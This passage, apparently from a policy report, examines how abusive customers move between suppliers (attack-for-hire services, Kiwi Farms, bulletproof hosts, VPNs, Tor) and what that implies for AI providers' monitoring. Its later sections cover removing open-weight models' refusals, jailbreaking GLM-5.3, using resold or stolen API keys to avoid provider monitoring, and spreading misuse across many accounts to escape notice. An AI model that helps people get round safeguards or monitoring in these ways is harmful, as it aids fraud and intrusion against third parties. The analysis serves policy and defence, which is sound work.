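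The services that returned after the first round got 80 to 90% fewer visits than before. But the number of attacks recovered, probably because customers found new services or other methods. The two largest services, which accounted for over half of the attacks that sites reported, survived both rounds. After the 2018 seizures, by contrast, two of the three largest closed, and the remaining one ended up with about 60% of the market. Closing a supplier can therefore leave a competitor with more customers, or let several small ones start up.

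The longest effect in the table came from HackForums' ban, which closed the place where buyers found sellers but removed no attack service. Many customers of these sites are unskilled and seem to give up when buying becomes a bit more trouble. Collier and colleagues cite a study of vDOS, a large attack service, in which only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin after PayPal closed the service's accounts.

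Persuasion also worked for a while. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people who searched for attack services that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while those on American targets continued to rise. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but growth resumed soon after it ended. Persuasion avoids displacement because a customer who decides not to attack anyone has no reason to look for another supplier. It probably works better on teenagers who think the service is legal than on professional criminals.

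### A forum that built its own protection

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members have organised harassment campaigns, especially against transgender and disabled people. PayPal, Visa and Mastercard dropped it in 2016, but a forum doesn't need daily payments from strangers as a pill seller does. Hundreds of hosts also refused it over the years, and none of this had a visible effect on its activity.

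The forum did need protection against DDoS attacks, and for years Cloudflare, an American company that handles a large share of internet traffic, provided it. In August 2022 a Canadian activist whom forum members had harassed began campaigning for Cloudflare to stop. Cloudflare withdrew on 3 September, citing an immediate threat to life. A Russian competitor, DDoS-Guard, dropped the forum two days later, and a third company, DiamWall, had dropped it by the middle of the month. Some of the world's largest network operators later refused to carry the forum's traffic. The forum was completely offline for about a week in September and another in October.

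In *No Easy Way Out*, Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) had copies of the forum's ten million public posts, so they could see who came back. By the end of 2022, posts, active users and traffic had each fallen by about half. The most active 9% of members had written 80% of the posts before the disruption. About half of them stayed and kept posting at nearly the same rate, but 87% of the casual members left.

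The forum's members were mostly displaced only temporarily. They used its channels on the messaging app Telegram while it was down, then returned when it came back. They didn't move to its main rival in noticeable numbers. The publicity also brought in nearly 1,500 new members. For the first two weeks, their posts scored two to two and a half times higher than usual on an automated measure of abusive language, then fell to the same level as everyone else's.

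The campaigners lost interest within weeks, while the forum's owner set up his own hosting company and wrote software to fend off attacks. Activity returned to its earlier level some time after the study period. Between May and July 2023, the forum then moved mainly to the dark web, which people need special software to visit. Vu and colleagues had no data on how much harassment took place outside the forum, so they couldn't tell whether its targets were any safer. The half of the core members who stayed may have been responsible for much of the harassment.

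If AI users are similar to these customers, bans will mostly remove people with a passing interest in misuse. That is worth doing because there may be many of them, but harm could fall by much less than the number of users who leave would suggest.

### When abuse is concentrated, suppliers can act

McColo was easy to identify because so much of the world's spam depended on it. It was also easy to cut off, because two companies provided its connections and neither gained much by keeping such a customer once the newspaper had contacted them. When harmful customers gather at a lax supplier, as the theory of adverse selection predicts, investigators know where to look and the companies that serve the supplier have a reason to act.

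Lax hosts responded by spreading their customers across ordinary hosting companies. MaxiDed's merchants used 394 such companies over the years. At its peak MaxiDed had 1,620 active servers, or about four per company if spread evenly. Noroozian and colleagues checked a sample of these servers at well-run hosts. For 76% of them, public records gave no sign that the host had passed the internet address on to another business, and none of the records mentioned MaxiDed. Complaints therefore counted against the ordinary host, which had thousands of honest customers, so the complaints didn't stand out.

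Even so, the business was concentrated in ways that outsiders couldn't see. Two of the merchants supplied 89% of the listings that allowed abuse, and 15 of the 394 companies hosted half of the servers sold for it. Pressure on those 15 might have raised the merchants' costs for a while, but the merchants had hundreds of other hosts to choose from. The two merchants would have been better targets, if anyone had known about them before the police seized the records.

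Attack-for-hire services also moved away from suppliers that cooperated with the police. American registrars had sold 88% of the domain names that police seized in December 2022, but only 69% of those seized the following May. Police seized only 13 names in May, so the shift may be partly chance. But a supplier that helps the police can expect some of its criminal customers to buy elsewhere next time.

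Governments have since put more pressure directly on bulletproof hosts. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had served the ransomware gang LockBit, and Dutch police seized 127 servers connected to it. In July the US Treasury sanctioned another Russian host, Aeza Group. By November it had also sanctioned Hypercore, a British company that it said Aeza was using to move its infrastructure beyond the reach of sanctions. Sanctions make it illegal for companies in the countries imposing them to do business with the host, leaving it fewer suppliers. It is unclear how much crime they have prevented, and Aeza's move suggests that a host can change its company name almost as easily as a spammer changes domain names.

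The November sanctions also covered Media Land and the man who ran it under the name Yalishanda. Six years earlier, Krebs on Security's *Meet the World's Biggest 'Bulletproof' Hoster* (2019) had reported that he had been running one of the most popular bulletproof hosts for at least a decade. Investigators knew him well, but he operated from Russia, where Western police couldn't arrest him. A lax supplier is easier to spot when abusive customers gather there, but this helps only if someone with power over the supplier is willing to use it.

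A lax AI provider's suppliers, including hosts of open-weight models, could apply the same pressure. But the provider could copy MaxiDed by spreading its customers' requests across accounts at many ordinary AI companies. Each company would see a small amount of misuse from what looked like separate customers, and would have little reason to suspect that one business was behind them.

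## What happened to VPN and anonymity services that keep no logs?

MaxiDed charged extra for tolerating crime, so honest people had little reason to pay for it. A *VPN* (virtual private network) sells privacy, which honest customers want as much as harmful ones do. A VPN company that keeps no records, much like an AI provider offering zero data retention, may know that some of its customers are doing harm but be unable to tell which ones.

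### What a VPN hides, and from whom

Without a VPN, a user's internet provider can see which websites they visit. Each website's operator can record the user's IP address, which the provider can match to their name. With a VPN, the user's computer encrypts its traffic and sends it to one of the VPN company's servers, which passes it on. The internet provider can then see only that the user has a VPN, and the website's operator sees the server's IP address, which the user shares with other customers.

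A VPN company can see where a user connects from and which sites they visit. A "no logs" promise means the company doesn't record this, so it has nothing to hand over if police ask later. But anyone who controls the servers could watch the traffic as it passes. Users also can't check for themselves that the company keeps its promise. Outside audits help, but an auditor can examine only what the systems are doing at the time.

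Tor, a free network run by volunteers, doesn't rely on a single company. It sends each connection through three computers in turn. The first has the user's address and the last, called the exit, has the site's address, but none of the three has both. As with a VPN, many people share each exit's address.

### Mullvad and IVPN withdraw a feature

A VPN server normally passes on only the connections that customers start. *Port forwarding* also lets in connections from outside, so a customer can run a service on his own device that people can reach from the internet (Vecsei, 2022, *WireGuard Port Forwarding enabled*). Visitors see only the VPN server's address, and the VPN company in effect acts as a web host without knowing what it hosts.

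Two VPN companies, Mullvad and IVPN, stopped supporting port forwarding in 2023. Mullvad's *Removing the support for forwarded ports* acknowledges that the feature had good uses, such as letting a friend reach a game server, but says some people "frequently used this feature to host undesirable content and malicious services". Police contacted Mullvad about them, other companies blacklisted its IP addresses, and some of the hosting companies it rented servers from cancelled its contracts.

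Abuse by some Mullvad customers harmed the honest ones because they shared IP addresses. If one customer used a server to spread malware, a website that checked a blacklist might block everyone else on that server too. Mullvad immediately stopped customers from opening new ports, and it removed the existing ones on 1 July.

IVPN followed on 29 June, two days before Mullvad's deadline. IVPN (2023) reported a "significant influx of new customers" since another popular VPN company, which it didn't name, made a similar change. It also said that police inquiries had increased considerably and that its relations with data centres were suffering. IVPN stopped offering the feature to new customers, and existing customers lost it on 30 September.

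Invented numbers can show how one company's decision could have such an effect on another. Suppose 500 customers of a large VPN company abuse forwarded ports, as do 50 of a small company's 50,000 customers. The large company withdraws the feature, and 200 of its abusers move to the small one. The small company's customer base grows by only 0.4%, but it now has five times as many abusers and probably about five times as many complaints. If it withdraws the feature too, its 250 abusers look for a third company.

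This is adverse selection acting on a single feature. New customers and police inquiries both increased at IVPN after its competitor dropped that feature. IVPN couldn't tell which newcomers were causing trouble, and many may have been honest people who had used the feature. Neither company published figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Another advantage of the remedy was that the companies did not have to identify anyone. IVPN said that it could not see what any particular customer did and that this had to stay so. Removing the feature for everyone screened out abusers because they valued it far more than did most honest customers, many of whom had never used it. Honest customers who did use it, for instance to run game or media servers, needed an alternative, and IVPN suggested free software that could do part of the job.

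Some of the abuse probably moved again. gHacks' *Mullvad VPN ends support for port forwarding* mentions ProtonVPN, Private Internet Access and Windscribe among the companies that still offered port forwarding. Mullvad and IVPN had solved their own problem, but their statements don't show whether people elsewhere suffered less abuse.

Both companies acted without any new law or fine, because abusive customers were making the service worse for other customers. Most AI providers don't face that pressure, because their honest customers hardly notice a fraudster's account.

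### Honest users behind a blocked address

Researchers have measured the blocking of all of a service's users for the abuse of some most thoroughly for Tor, because the addresses of its exits are public. *Do You See What I See?* (Khattak et al., 2016) compared connections to nearly every IPv4 address through Tor exits and from ordinary computers. At least 1.3 million addresses that accepted an ordinary connection refused one from Tor. Of the 1,000 most popular websites, 3.67% blocked Tor users from their front pages. Some sites had chosen to exclude Tor, while others had automatic defences that responded to one person's abuse by blocking everyone on the same exit, which the paper calls "fate-sharing".

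A year later, Singh, Nithyanand and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing the Nature and Dynamics of Tor Exit Blocking*, found more obstruction. They used a full web browser and counted obstacles such as puzzles that only Tor users had to solve. About 20% of their attempts to load the front pages of the top 500 sites met some form of discrimination. Other sites showed Tor users the front page but obstructed them later. The film database IMDb, for example, blocked them when they tried to log in.

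In February 2017, Singh and colleagues also checked addresses against commercial blacklists, excluding those that listed Tor as a matter of policy. They found 88% of Tor exits on at least one list, compared with 69% for the free servers of HideMyAss, a commercial VPN; about 10% for VPNGate, another free service; and 0.3% for a large American university. Paid VPN servers may be blacklisted less often than free ones, but the gap between the two VPNs suggests that services offering similar privacy can have very different reputations.

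A blacklist entry prompted by a few complaints can affect many people. One long-running Tor exit had an estimated 59,000 users at any one time, and its operator received a complaint about once every six days. But one complaint email may cover thousands of attempts to guess a password, and many victims never complain. Complaint rates also vary widely between exits. Those that Singh and colleagues ran drew more than 600 times as many complaints per user as the long-running exit.

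Tor's experience also suggests that removing a feature helps when much of the abuse depends on it. Singh and colleagues obtained nearly three million complaints sent to one group of exit operators, 99.7% of them about copyright. Copyright complaints later stopped dominating, possibly because Tor's default settings had begun to block the channels file-sharing programs normally use. But when the researchers blocked more channels, including those for remote login and chat, on some of their own exits, complaints and blacklisting didn't fall noticeably. Most abuse went through ordinary web access, which no exit can block and still be useful.

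An AI provider that doesn't identify its users would have the same difficulty. It could withhold a tool that scans networks for weaknesses, and few honest users would miss it. But a fraudster who wants convincing emails needs only the ability to write, and the provider couldn't withhold that because its other users are paying for it.

Singh and colleagues suggest a more precise approach, which is to detect and slow down the floods of traffic that many attacks through Tor involve. A website can do this without knowing who sent the traffic. They also favour short bans. One blacklist they studied dropped addresses after a few hours, so an honest user who arrived the next day wasn't blocked for what a stranger had done.

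### How many of the users are harmful?

Estimates of how much Tor traffic is harmful vary widely. Singh and colleagues quote Cloudflare's claim that 94% of requests from Tor were malicious, while another security company put the share at 48%, compared with 38% for other traffic. A developer writing for the Tor Project questioned whether Cloudflare had counted all traffic from a Tor exit as malicious once that exit had sent any malicious traffic.

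Even an accurate count of requests is a poor measure of how many users are malicious, because attackers use software that sends requests far faster than a person can. Suppose 99 honest people each load ten pages while one attacker's program sends 10,000 requests. The attacker is 1% of the users but sends 91% of the requests. Akamai, which delivers web pages for other companies, found that a request from Tor was 30 times as likely to be an attack as one from elsewhere, but that Tor users were just as likely as other people to buy something from an online shop.

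*The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network* (Jardine, Lindner and Owenson, 2020) estimates that on an average day, about 6.7% of Tor users in an average country visit *hidden services*, sites that exist only inside the network. People use these sites disproportionately for illicit purposes, such as buying drugs or sharing images of child abuse. The estimate is based on data from the computers where people enter Tor.

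The 6.7% may overstate the number of harmful users, because not every hidden service is harmful. Lindner concedes this in *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?* but argues that most visits to hidden services go to content that is bad for society. Counts of sites and counts of visits can differ greatly. A 2013 survey cited by *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* found that 17.6% of 1,171 hidden services shared images of child abuse, but measurements of visits found that such sites were the most popular.

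The figure also leaves out people who use Tor to break into ordinary companies' websites, because they don't visit a hidden service to do it. Such attacks make up most of the complaints that aren't about copyright. The figure is also daily, so it misses someone who visits a drug market once a month and reads the news on other days. The share of Tor users who ever do harm through it could therefore be well above or below 6.7%. If the figure were exactly right, a website that blocked Tor would turn away about 14 harmless users for every harmful one.

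The share was also higher in countries that the monitoring group Freedom House rates as free (7.8%) than in those it rates as not free (4.8%). Lindner explains that people in countries such as Iran, Russia and China mostly use Tor to reach ordinary websites. As with Service B in the earlier example, the proportion of suspicious users depends on both how many honest people need the service and how many criminals it attracts.

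There is less evidence about the customers of commercial VPNs than about Tor users. Researchers can run part of the Tor network and count what passes through it, but a VPN's traffic goes only through the company's own servers, and companies like IVPN deliberately don't monitor it. A survey could provide information about honest customers, but criminals would have little reason to answer truthfully. Outsiders mostly have to rely on complaints, blacklists and the companies' statements, all of which result from the trouble some customers cause and provide little information about the rest.

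### Services built for criminals

Some VPNs advertise directly to criminals. In June 2021, police in Europe, the United States and Canada seized the servers and web addresses of DoubleVPN, which Eurojust's *Coordinated action cuts off access to VPN service used by ransomware groups* calls a "safe haven" for cybercriminals. Police took 15 servers in a similar operation against VPNLab.net, according to OCCRP's *Police in 10 Countries Shut Down VPN Service Used by Cybercriminals*.

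French and Dutch investigators shut down First VPN on 19 and 20 May 2026. The service had promised customers that it stored no data, answered to no jurisdiction and would never cooperate with the authorities, according to Eurojust (2026), the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors. Before the shutdown, the investigators got inside the service and collected data on its users' traffic. The Dutch police wrote in *First VPN criminal VPN service taken offline* that its customers "mistakenly believed themselves to be safe".

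The Record's *Europe dismantles VPN service used by cybercriminals to hide ransomware attacks* reports that the investigators also obtained a database of First VPN's users. French police estimated that the service had up to 5,000 users. Heise's *Europol takes down VPN service* reports that investigators identified 506 users and that at least 25 ransomware groups had used the service. The security company Bitdefender, which took part in the operation, says that the EU police agency Europol sent out 83 intelligence packages and that the data helped 21 investigations.

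First VPN's customers were worth pursuing because they had gathered on one service that honest people avoided. Europol found First VPN in almost every major cybercrime investigation it supported, so one infiltration could produce leads in many cases. If the same 5,000 people had been scattered among a million customers of an ordinary VPN, police watching the traffic would have seen 199 other people for each suspect, and a judge would have been much less likely to allow the surveillance.

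The same logic applies to other services that criminals share, such as bulletproof hosting. When Dutch police seized dozens of servers from a bulletproof host in October 2026, they gained information on more than 3,000 customers and began looking for them (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime*).

These operations are slow, however. Eurojust opened its case on First VPN in May 2022 and held 16 coordination meetings before the closure four years later. Criminals used the service throughout that time. First VPN was already advertising on criminal forums when the case opened, less than a year after police closed DoubleVPN. The counts of suspects and leads also don't measure how much crime the operation prevented, since many of the 5,000 may have moved to another service.

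Criminals also have alternatives that don't look like VPNs. Eurojust's *Servers used for cybercrime around the world taken down* (2026) reports that in March 2026, authorities from eight countries acted against a service that infected devices in 102 countries with malicious software and sold access to their internet connections. A criminal who uses a family's connection this way has an address that is less likely to be blacklisted than a VPN's. Such a service presumably becomes more useful to criminals as more websites block shared addresses.

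### Could police do the same to an AI service for criminals?

An AI service that advertised to criminals would be a tempting target for police for the same reasons, and it might yield even better evidence. Websites encrypt most of their traffic, so police inside a VPN often learn which site a customer visited but not what he did there. Most AI services have to process prompts as readable text, so police who controlled one could read a fraudster's plan as he typed it, even if the service had promised to keep no logs. They might still not know his name if he paid in cryptocurrency and connected through a VPN, but they could look in his prompts for the intended victims and warn them.

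Fear of infiltration could also deter customers. Police told First VPN's users that they had been identified, and anyone who read about it has reason to doubt other services that make the same promises. A harmful user can't tell a real criminal service from one that police already control. In the earlier payoff calculation, his chance of detection may be higher at a service for criminals than at an ordinary AI provider with weak monitoring, where he is one customer among thousands of honest ones.

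That would make the ordinary provider the better hiding place, and police would find it much harder to justify watching everyone there. An AI company that keeps no logs because its customers want privacy is more like Mullvad than First VPN. It would have to deal with abuse mainly by choosing which features to offer and by using checks that don't require a record.

Harmful users of AI also have less need to gather in one place. An address that only one person uses identifies that person, so people who want to hide their connections have to share servers with others, whether honest or criminal. But someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't need other users or a provider, and leaves no shared server for police to seize.

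## What can a harmful user get without being watched?

A harmful user who runs a model at home can use only models he can download. The better those models are, the less monitoring he will tolerate before leaving a strict provider, as in the earlier payoff calculation. The practical value of monitoring therefore depends on how good the unmonitored models are and how easily he can use a monitored one under someone else's name.

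### How far behind are open-weight models?

*Capability lag* is how many months or years the models people can use without monitoring are behind the best monitored ones. Researchers usually measure it by testing an open-weight model and looking up when a closed model (one whose developer keeps the parameters private) first did as well.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tests them on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) repeats the attack test on three new networks with stronger security.

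Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into indexes. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber skills index, and Epoch AI had earlier used one of general ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a different general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In the table, the GLM models come from Z.ai and the Kimi model from Moonshot, both Chinese companies.

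| Measured by | Open-weight model | Type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | New simulated networks | About 5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best models since January | Index of general ability | 4 months on average |
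| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Index of general ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Index of general ability | 177 days |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each group tested. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index when it came out. But NIST, the US standards agency, found that Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) in 41 samples, while the models best at hacking averaged 20. GLM-5.2, by contrast, did relatively better on hacking. CAISI, the AI centre within NIST, found it comparable to a closed model six months older overall, but to one only four months older on hacking. A hacker can pick whichever open-weight model hacks best, so he learns little from an average across models or subjects.

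The lag also depends on when it is measured. It grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, then drops suddenly. Raschka's 93 days consist of the 64-day lag when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November and the 29 days that had passed since.

Public tests may also make open-weight models look more capable than they are, because developers can prepare for them. According to *How far behind are open models?*, open-weight models are 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Part of that difference may instead come from how the private tests are run, since testers often use outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and some hosts run the models badly. AISI thinks its own results slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

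The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers an explanation for that model's weakness at hacking. Developers often improve a model through distillation, which means training it on a better model's answers. If American providers block answers about hacking, their rivals can't train on those answers. Strict monitoring at one provider would then make the unmonitored alternatives worse at hacking, a benefit missing from the earlier payoff model. The effect can't be very strong, though, because GLM-5.3, released a month after Kimi K3, came third on the same exploit test among the models Z.ai tried, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

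How much a harmful user loses by using a model a few months behind the best closed model depends on the task. AISI estimates the length of the longest hacking task that the best models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, when the best closed model can do a ten-hour task, a model four months behind can do one of about five and a half hours, and a model seven months behind can do one of about three and a half. The older model is much less useful for breaking into a company's whole network, but probably just as useful for writing a fraudulent email, which takes a person ten minutes.

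### Models with their refusals removed

A capable model doesn't help a fraudster if it refuses his requests. Most developers of open-weight models train them to refuse some requests, but anyone with the parameters can often reverse that training.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to count the "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The site listed about 700,000 language models in June 2024, too many to install and test, so the researchers looked at what each model was built from. Many model pages name the older model that a developer started from and the data used to retrain it. If the older model didn't refuse requests and the developer had removed all refusals from the new data, the new model probably won't refuse either.

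The researchers began with 1,218 models they knew to be uncensored and 171 labelled datasets. Software then spread those labels through a network of 17,104 related models and marked 11,598 as uncensored. The researchers checked 84 of these at random and confirmed that all 84 were uncensored. Given the sample size, probably under 4% of the marked models were mislabelled, but the check doesn't measure how many uncensored models the software missed.

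Download counts can overstate criminal use. People had downloaded 25 of the models over a million times each, and the most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, over 19 million times. But Mistral-7B-v0.1 is an ordinary base model that its developer never trained to refuse requests. Honest programmers build on such models, so its downloads are almost no evidence of crime.

There was much less evidence of criminal use. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings involving uncensored models, mostly for text-based erotic role-play, malicious code and help with hacking. They also found 52 web services and 229 free programs built on such models, and most of the free programs were for uncensored chat. The 32 listings are a poor measure of private use, since someone who runs a model at home has no reason to advertise it. Experienced forum members were also teaching newcomers to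 build their own substitutes for paid criminal chatbots, which would reduce the number of listings while increasing use.

These counts come from a period when the modified models were mostly small. The examples Lin and colleagues name have 7 to 13 billion parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion. By 2026 a hacker also had less need for a modified model. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked on protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI also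 reports that refusals barely hindered its tests of open-weight models.

### What it costs to run one

The best open-weight models don't fit on a home computer. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, puts their size at 3 trillion parameters. At the usual two bytes each, the parameters fill 6 terabytes of memory, or 1.5 terabytes if compressed to half a byte each. The largest gaming graphics cards have 32 gigabytes, so even the compressed version would need 47 of them. A server with eight of the biggest data-centre chips can hold that version, but it costs several hundred thousand dollars.

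Renting is cheaper but still wasteful for one person. Suppose a suitable server costs $40 an hour. Moonshot charges $10 per million tokens of output and $2 per million of input (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The $40 would buy four million tokens of output from Moonshot, or about three million words, which is more than a lone fraudster can use in an hour. He would also need to know how to run a model across several chips, which professional hosts sometimes get wrong. And the company renting him the server would have a record of his account, even if it never looked at his prompts.

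So a harmful user would probably use a host that doesn't watch closely. Price wouldn't stop him. A long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Limited supply sometimes would. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Once Moonshot had published the weights, other companies could meet the demand by hosting the model themselves.

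An experiment in October suggests that some providers notice little. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 build web pages that steal files from anyone who visits them with the Firefox browser. They spent over $100,000 on requests to companies that run the model, and neither the companies nor the model stopped them. They had described the work as a security exercise, but a criminal could have given the same description. The companies may have kept logs that police could use later, so "without being watched" here means only that nobody intervened.

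Someone who wants to avoid providers entirely has to use a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the best models of a year earlier or less. If the doubling time of 4.7 months also applied to these smaller models, one that lagged by a full year could complete hacking tasks about one sixth as long as the best models can. Installing a model takes modest skill, since Lin and colleagues allowed at least ten minutes for it and the forums they studied supplied instructions.

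### Using a watched model under someone else's name

A harmful user who needs the best model can buy access to it from someone other than the provider. Sellers offer whole accounts, shares in an account, and API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software to the provider. Anyone with a key can send requests, which are billed to its owner. Some of this access is stolen. Other sellers forward their customers' requests through their own accounts.

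Google's analysts have cited discounts of up to 97% from account sellers, which would cut the price of a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Some sellers cheat their customers, who can't easily complain to the police. Buyers can't tell which accounts will soon fail, the same problem Akerlof described for used cars in "The Market for 'Lemons'". Some sellers promise to replace any account that the provider bans, which works like a warranty by shifting the loss to the seller.

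Harmful users can keep stolen access long enough to do serious damage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, thought to be affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who took AI keys from companies they had broken into. They used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A politically motivated hacker also used stolen keys to run a campaign against several victims. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so three weeks may not be typical.

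Resale undermines monitoring by breaking the link between an account and a person. If the account was stolen, the provider checked the identity of the honest company that opened it, and investigators who follow the logs will reach that company. A ban punishes the company too. The company's months of ordinary use may also make the thief's requests look less suspicious. If an intermediary puts 20 customers through one account, a fraudster's questions are mixed with those of 19 other people, which makes it harder to build up evidence from the logs over time. But sharing also leaves signs. An account that is active day and night in six languages may attract attention well before anyone notices a particular crime.

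The buyer still faces some scrutiny, because classifiers check each request whichever account sends it. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found misuse of its smaller models. It found only one case, of distillation, involving its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and it credits their safeguards. An intermediary who relays requests can also read them, and police could infiltrate the intermediary, as they did First VPN.

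The price of resold access could help to show how well a provider's screening works. For a seller who guarantees a month's use, the price should be roughly

*cost of obtaining one account × accounts used up per month + profit*

Suppose an account with A costs the seller $5 and lasts a month. The seller can charge a little over $5 for a month's access. If A learns to close such accounts within three days, the seller needs ten a month and has to charge over $50. If A's identity check also raises the cost of each account to $30, the price passes $300. That is more than A's better model was worth to the fraudster in the earlier example, so he would settle for B's. If the price is below what the better model is worth to him, A's screening costs him money but doesn't yet change what he can do.

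A provider could track this price by making test purchases, as the brand owners did with pill sellers, and recording how long each account lasts. It would have to interpret the results carefully, because a low price may mean buyers expect to be cheated. The price of a stolen key depends on how well the provider's customers guard their keys, and hardly at all on identity checks. Honest people in countries where the provider doesn't sell may also bid the price up. Comparing guaranteed accounts from established sellers, across several providers in the same month, would remove some of these problems.

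### What does a few months' delay buy?

The lag postpones the harm and gives defenders time to prepare. Preparation helps most against intrusion, because a repaired flaw stays repaired. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone, about five months after Mythos Preview. Axios reports that Z.ai added a little time by letting security partners use GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it released the weights.

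Finding a flaw is only the first step, since someone has to fix it and users have to install the fix. Suppose defenders find 10,000 flaws on the first day and then repair half of those remaining in each fixed period. The number still open when an unwatched model arrives is

*10,000 × 0.5^(lag ÷ time to repair half)*

| Time to repair half | 3-month lag | 5-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
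| 1 month | 1,250 | 310 | 80 |
| 2 months | 3,500 | 1,800 | 880 |
| 6 months | 7,100 | 5,600 | 4,500 |

With slow repairs, even a seven-month lag leaves nearly half the flaws open. Fixes can also help attackers. In the Firefox experiment, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and broke into all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Once the researchers had built their test system, each attack took under two days and cost about $1,000 in computing. A lag protects against flaws exposed this way only until an unwatched model is good enough to exploit them. After that, Mozilla has to ship its fixes within hours or days. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed.

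Some commentators doubt that the delay achieved much. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that nobody could keep such abilities from criminals any longer. Over a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert wrote that there was little public sign of harm, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been open from the start. After a wave of serious flaws came to light in October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but said he was nervous about it. He points out that an attacker who can break into Firefox still has to get victims to visit his page. But the quiet months after GLM-5.3's release don't show what would have happened in April, when defenders hadn't yet found those 10,000 flaws.

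The lag gives almost no protection against email fraud, because open-weight models have long been good enough for it. It could matter for newer methods, such as a program that holds a convincing phone conversation in a relative's voice. A bank might use five months to change how it confirms large transfers, but its customers' habits would change more slowly.

Delay helps even less against fake sexual images. Image generators that run on a home computer have been public since 2022, and a teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate doesn't need the best one. The victim also can't fix anything in advance to prevent it. Provider monitoring may still stop people who would use a website but wouldn't bother to install a model, just as closing attack-for-hire services stopped some casual customers.

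For biological weapons, the lag between the best models and open-weight ones is short compared with the time needed to build defences. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the best models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and solving problems with experiments, and estimates that open-weight models are four to eight months behind overall. Those tests measure the quality of advice, and an attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. Stockpiles, new vaccines and better ventilation usually take years, so five months of preparation would achieve little. Delaying access could still be valuable because the possible harm is so large. If unwatched access to some new ability added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people, it would add 1,000 expected deaths a year, and a five-month lag would prevent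 about 400 of them.

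## Which AI services have harmful users chosen so far?

By late 2026, a harmful user could get a barely monitored model only a few months behind the best. The payoff model predicts that, by then, people with simple tasks would have left the strict services while those with difficult tasks would have stayed. Security companies and academics have studied which models criminals use, and their findings seem to conflict. Some describe a move to unmonitored open-weight models, while others find that criminals mostly use Claude and ChatGPT.

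### Signs of a move to unrestricted models

The security company ReliaQuest (2026) reported in June that criminals' preference had shifted to "uncensored" open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. Forum users accepted that these were less capable than the leading closed models, but they found them more predictable, could run them privately, and didn't have to worry that a provider would end a session in the middle of an attack. One wrote that OpenAI's GPT models had been "unusable for a long time now". Another said of the newest closed models that "even the smartest model will be useless" to them unless they could get past its restrictions. In the payoff model, an AI that refuses a task has a quality of zero for that task, however capable it is otherwise.

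ReliaQuest's announcement gives no counts, so the shift could involve most criminals or a vocal minority. The company sells protection against AI-assisted attacks, but that gives it no obvious reason to favour one model over another.

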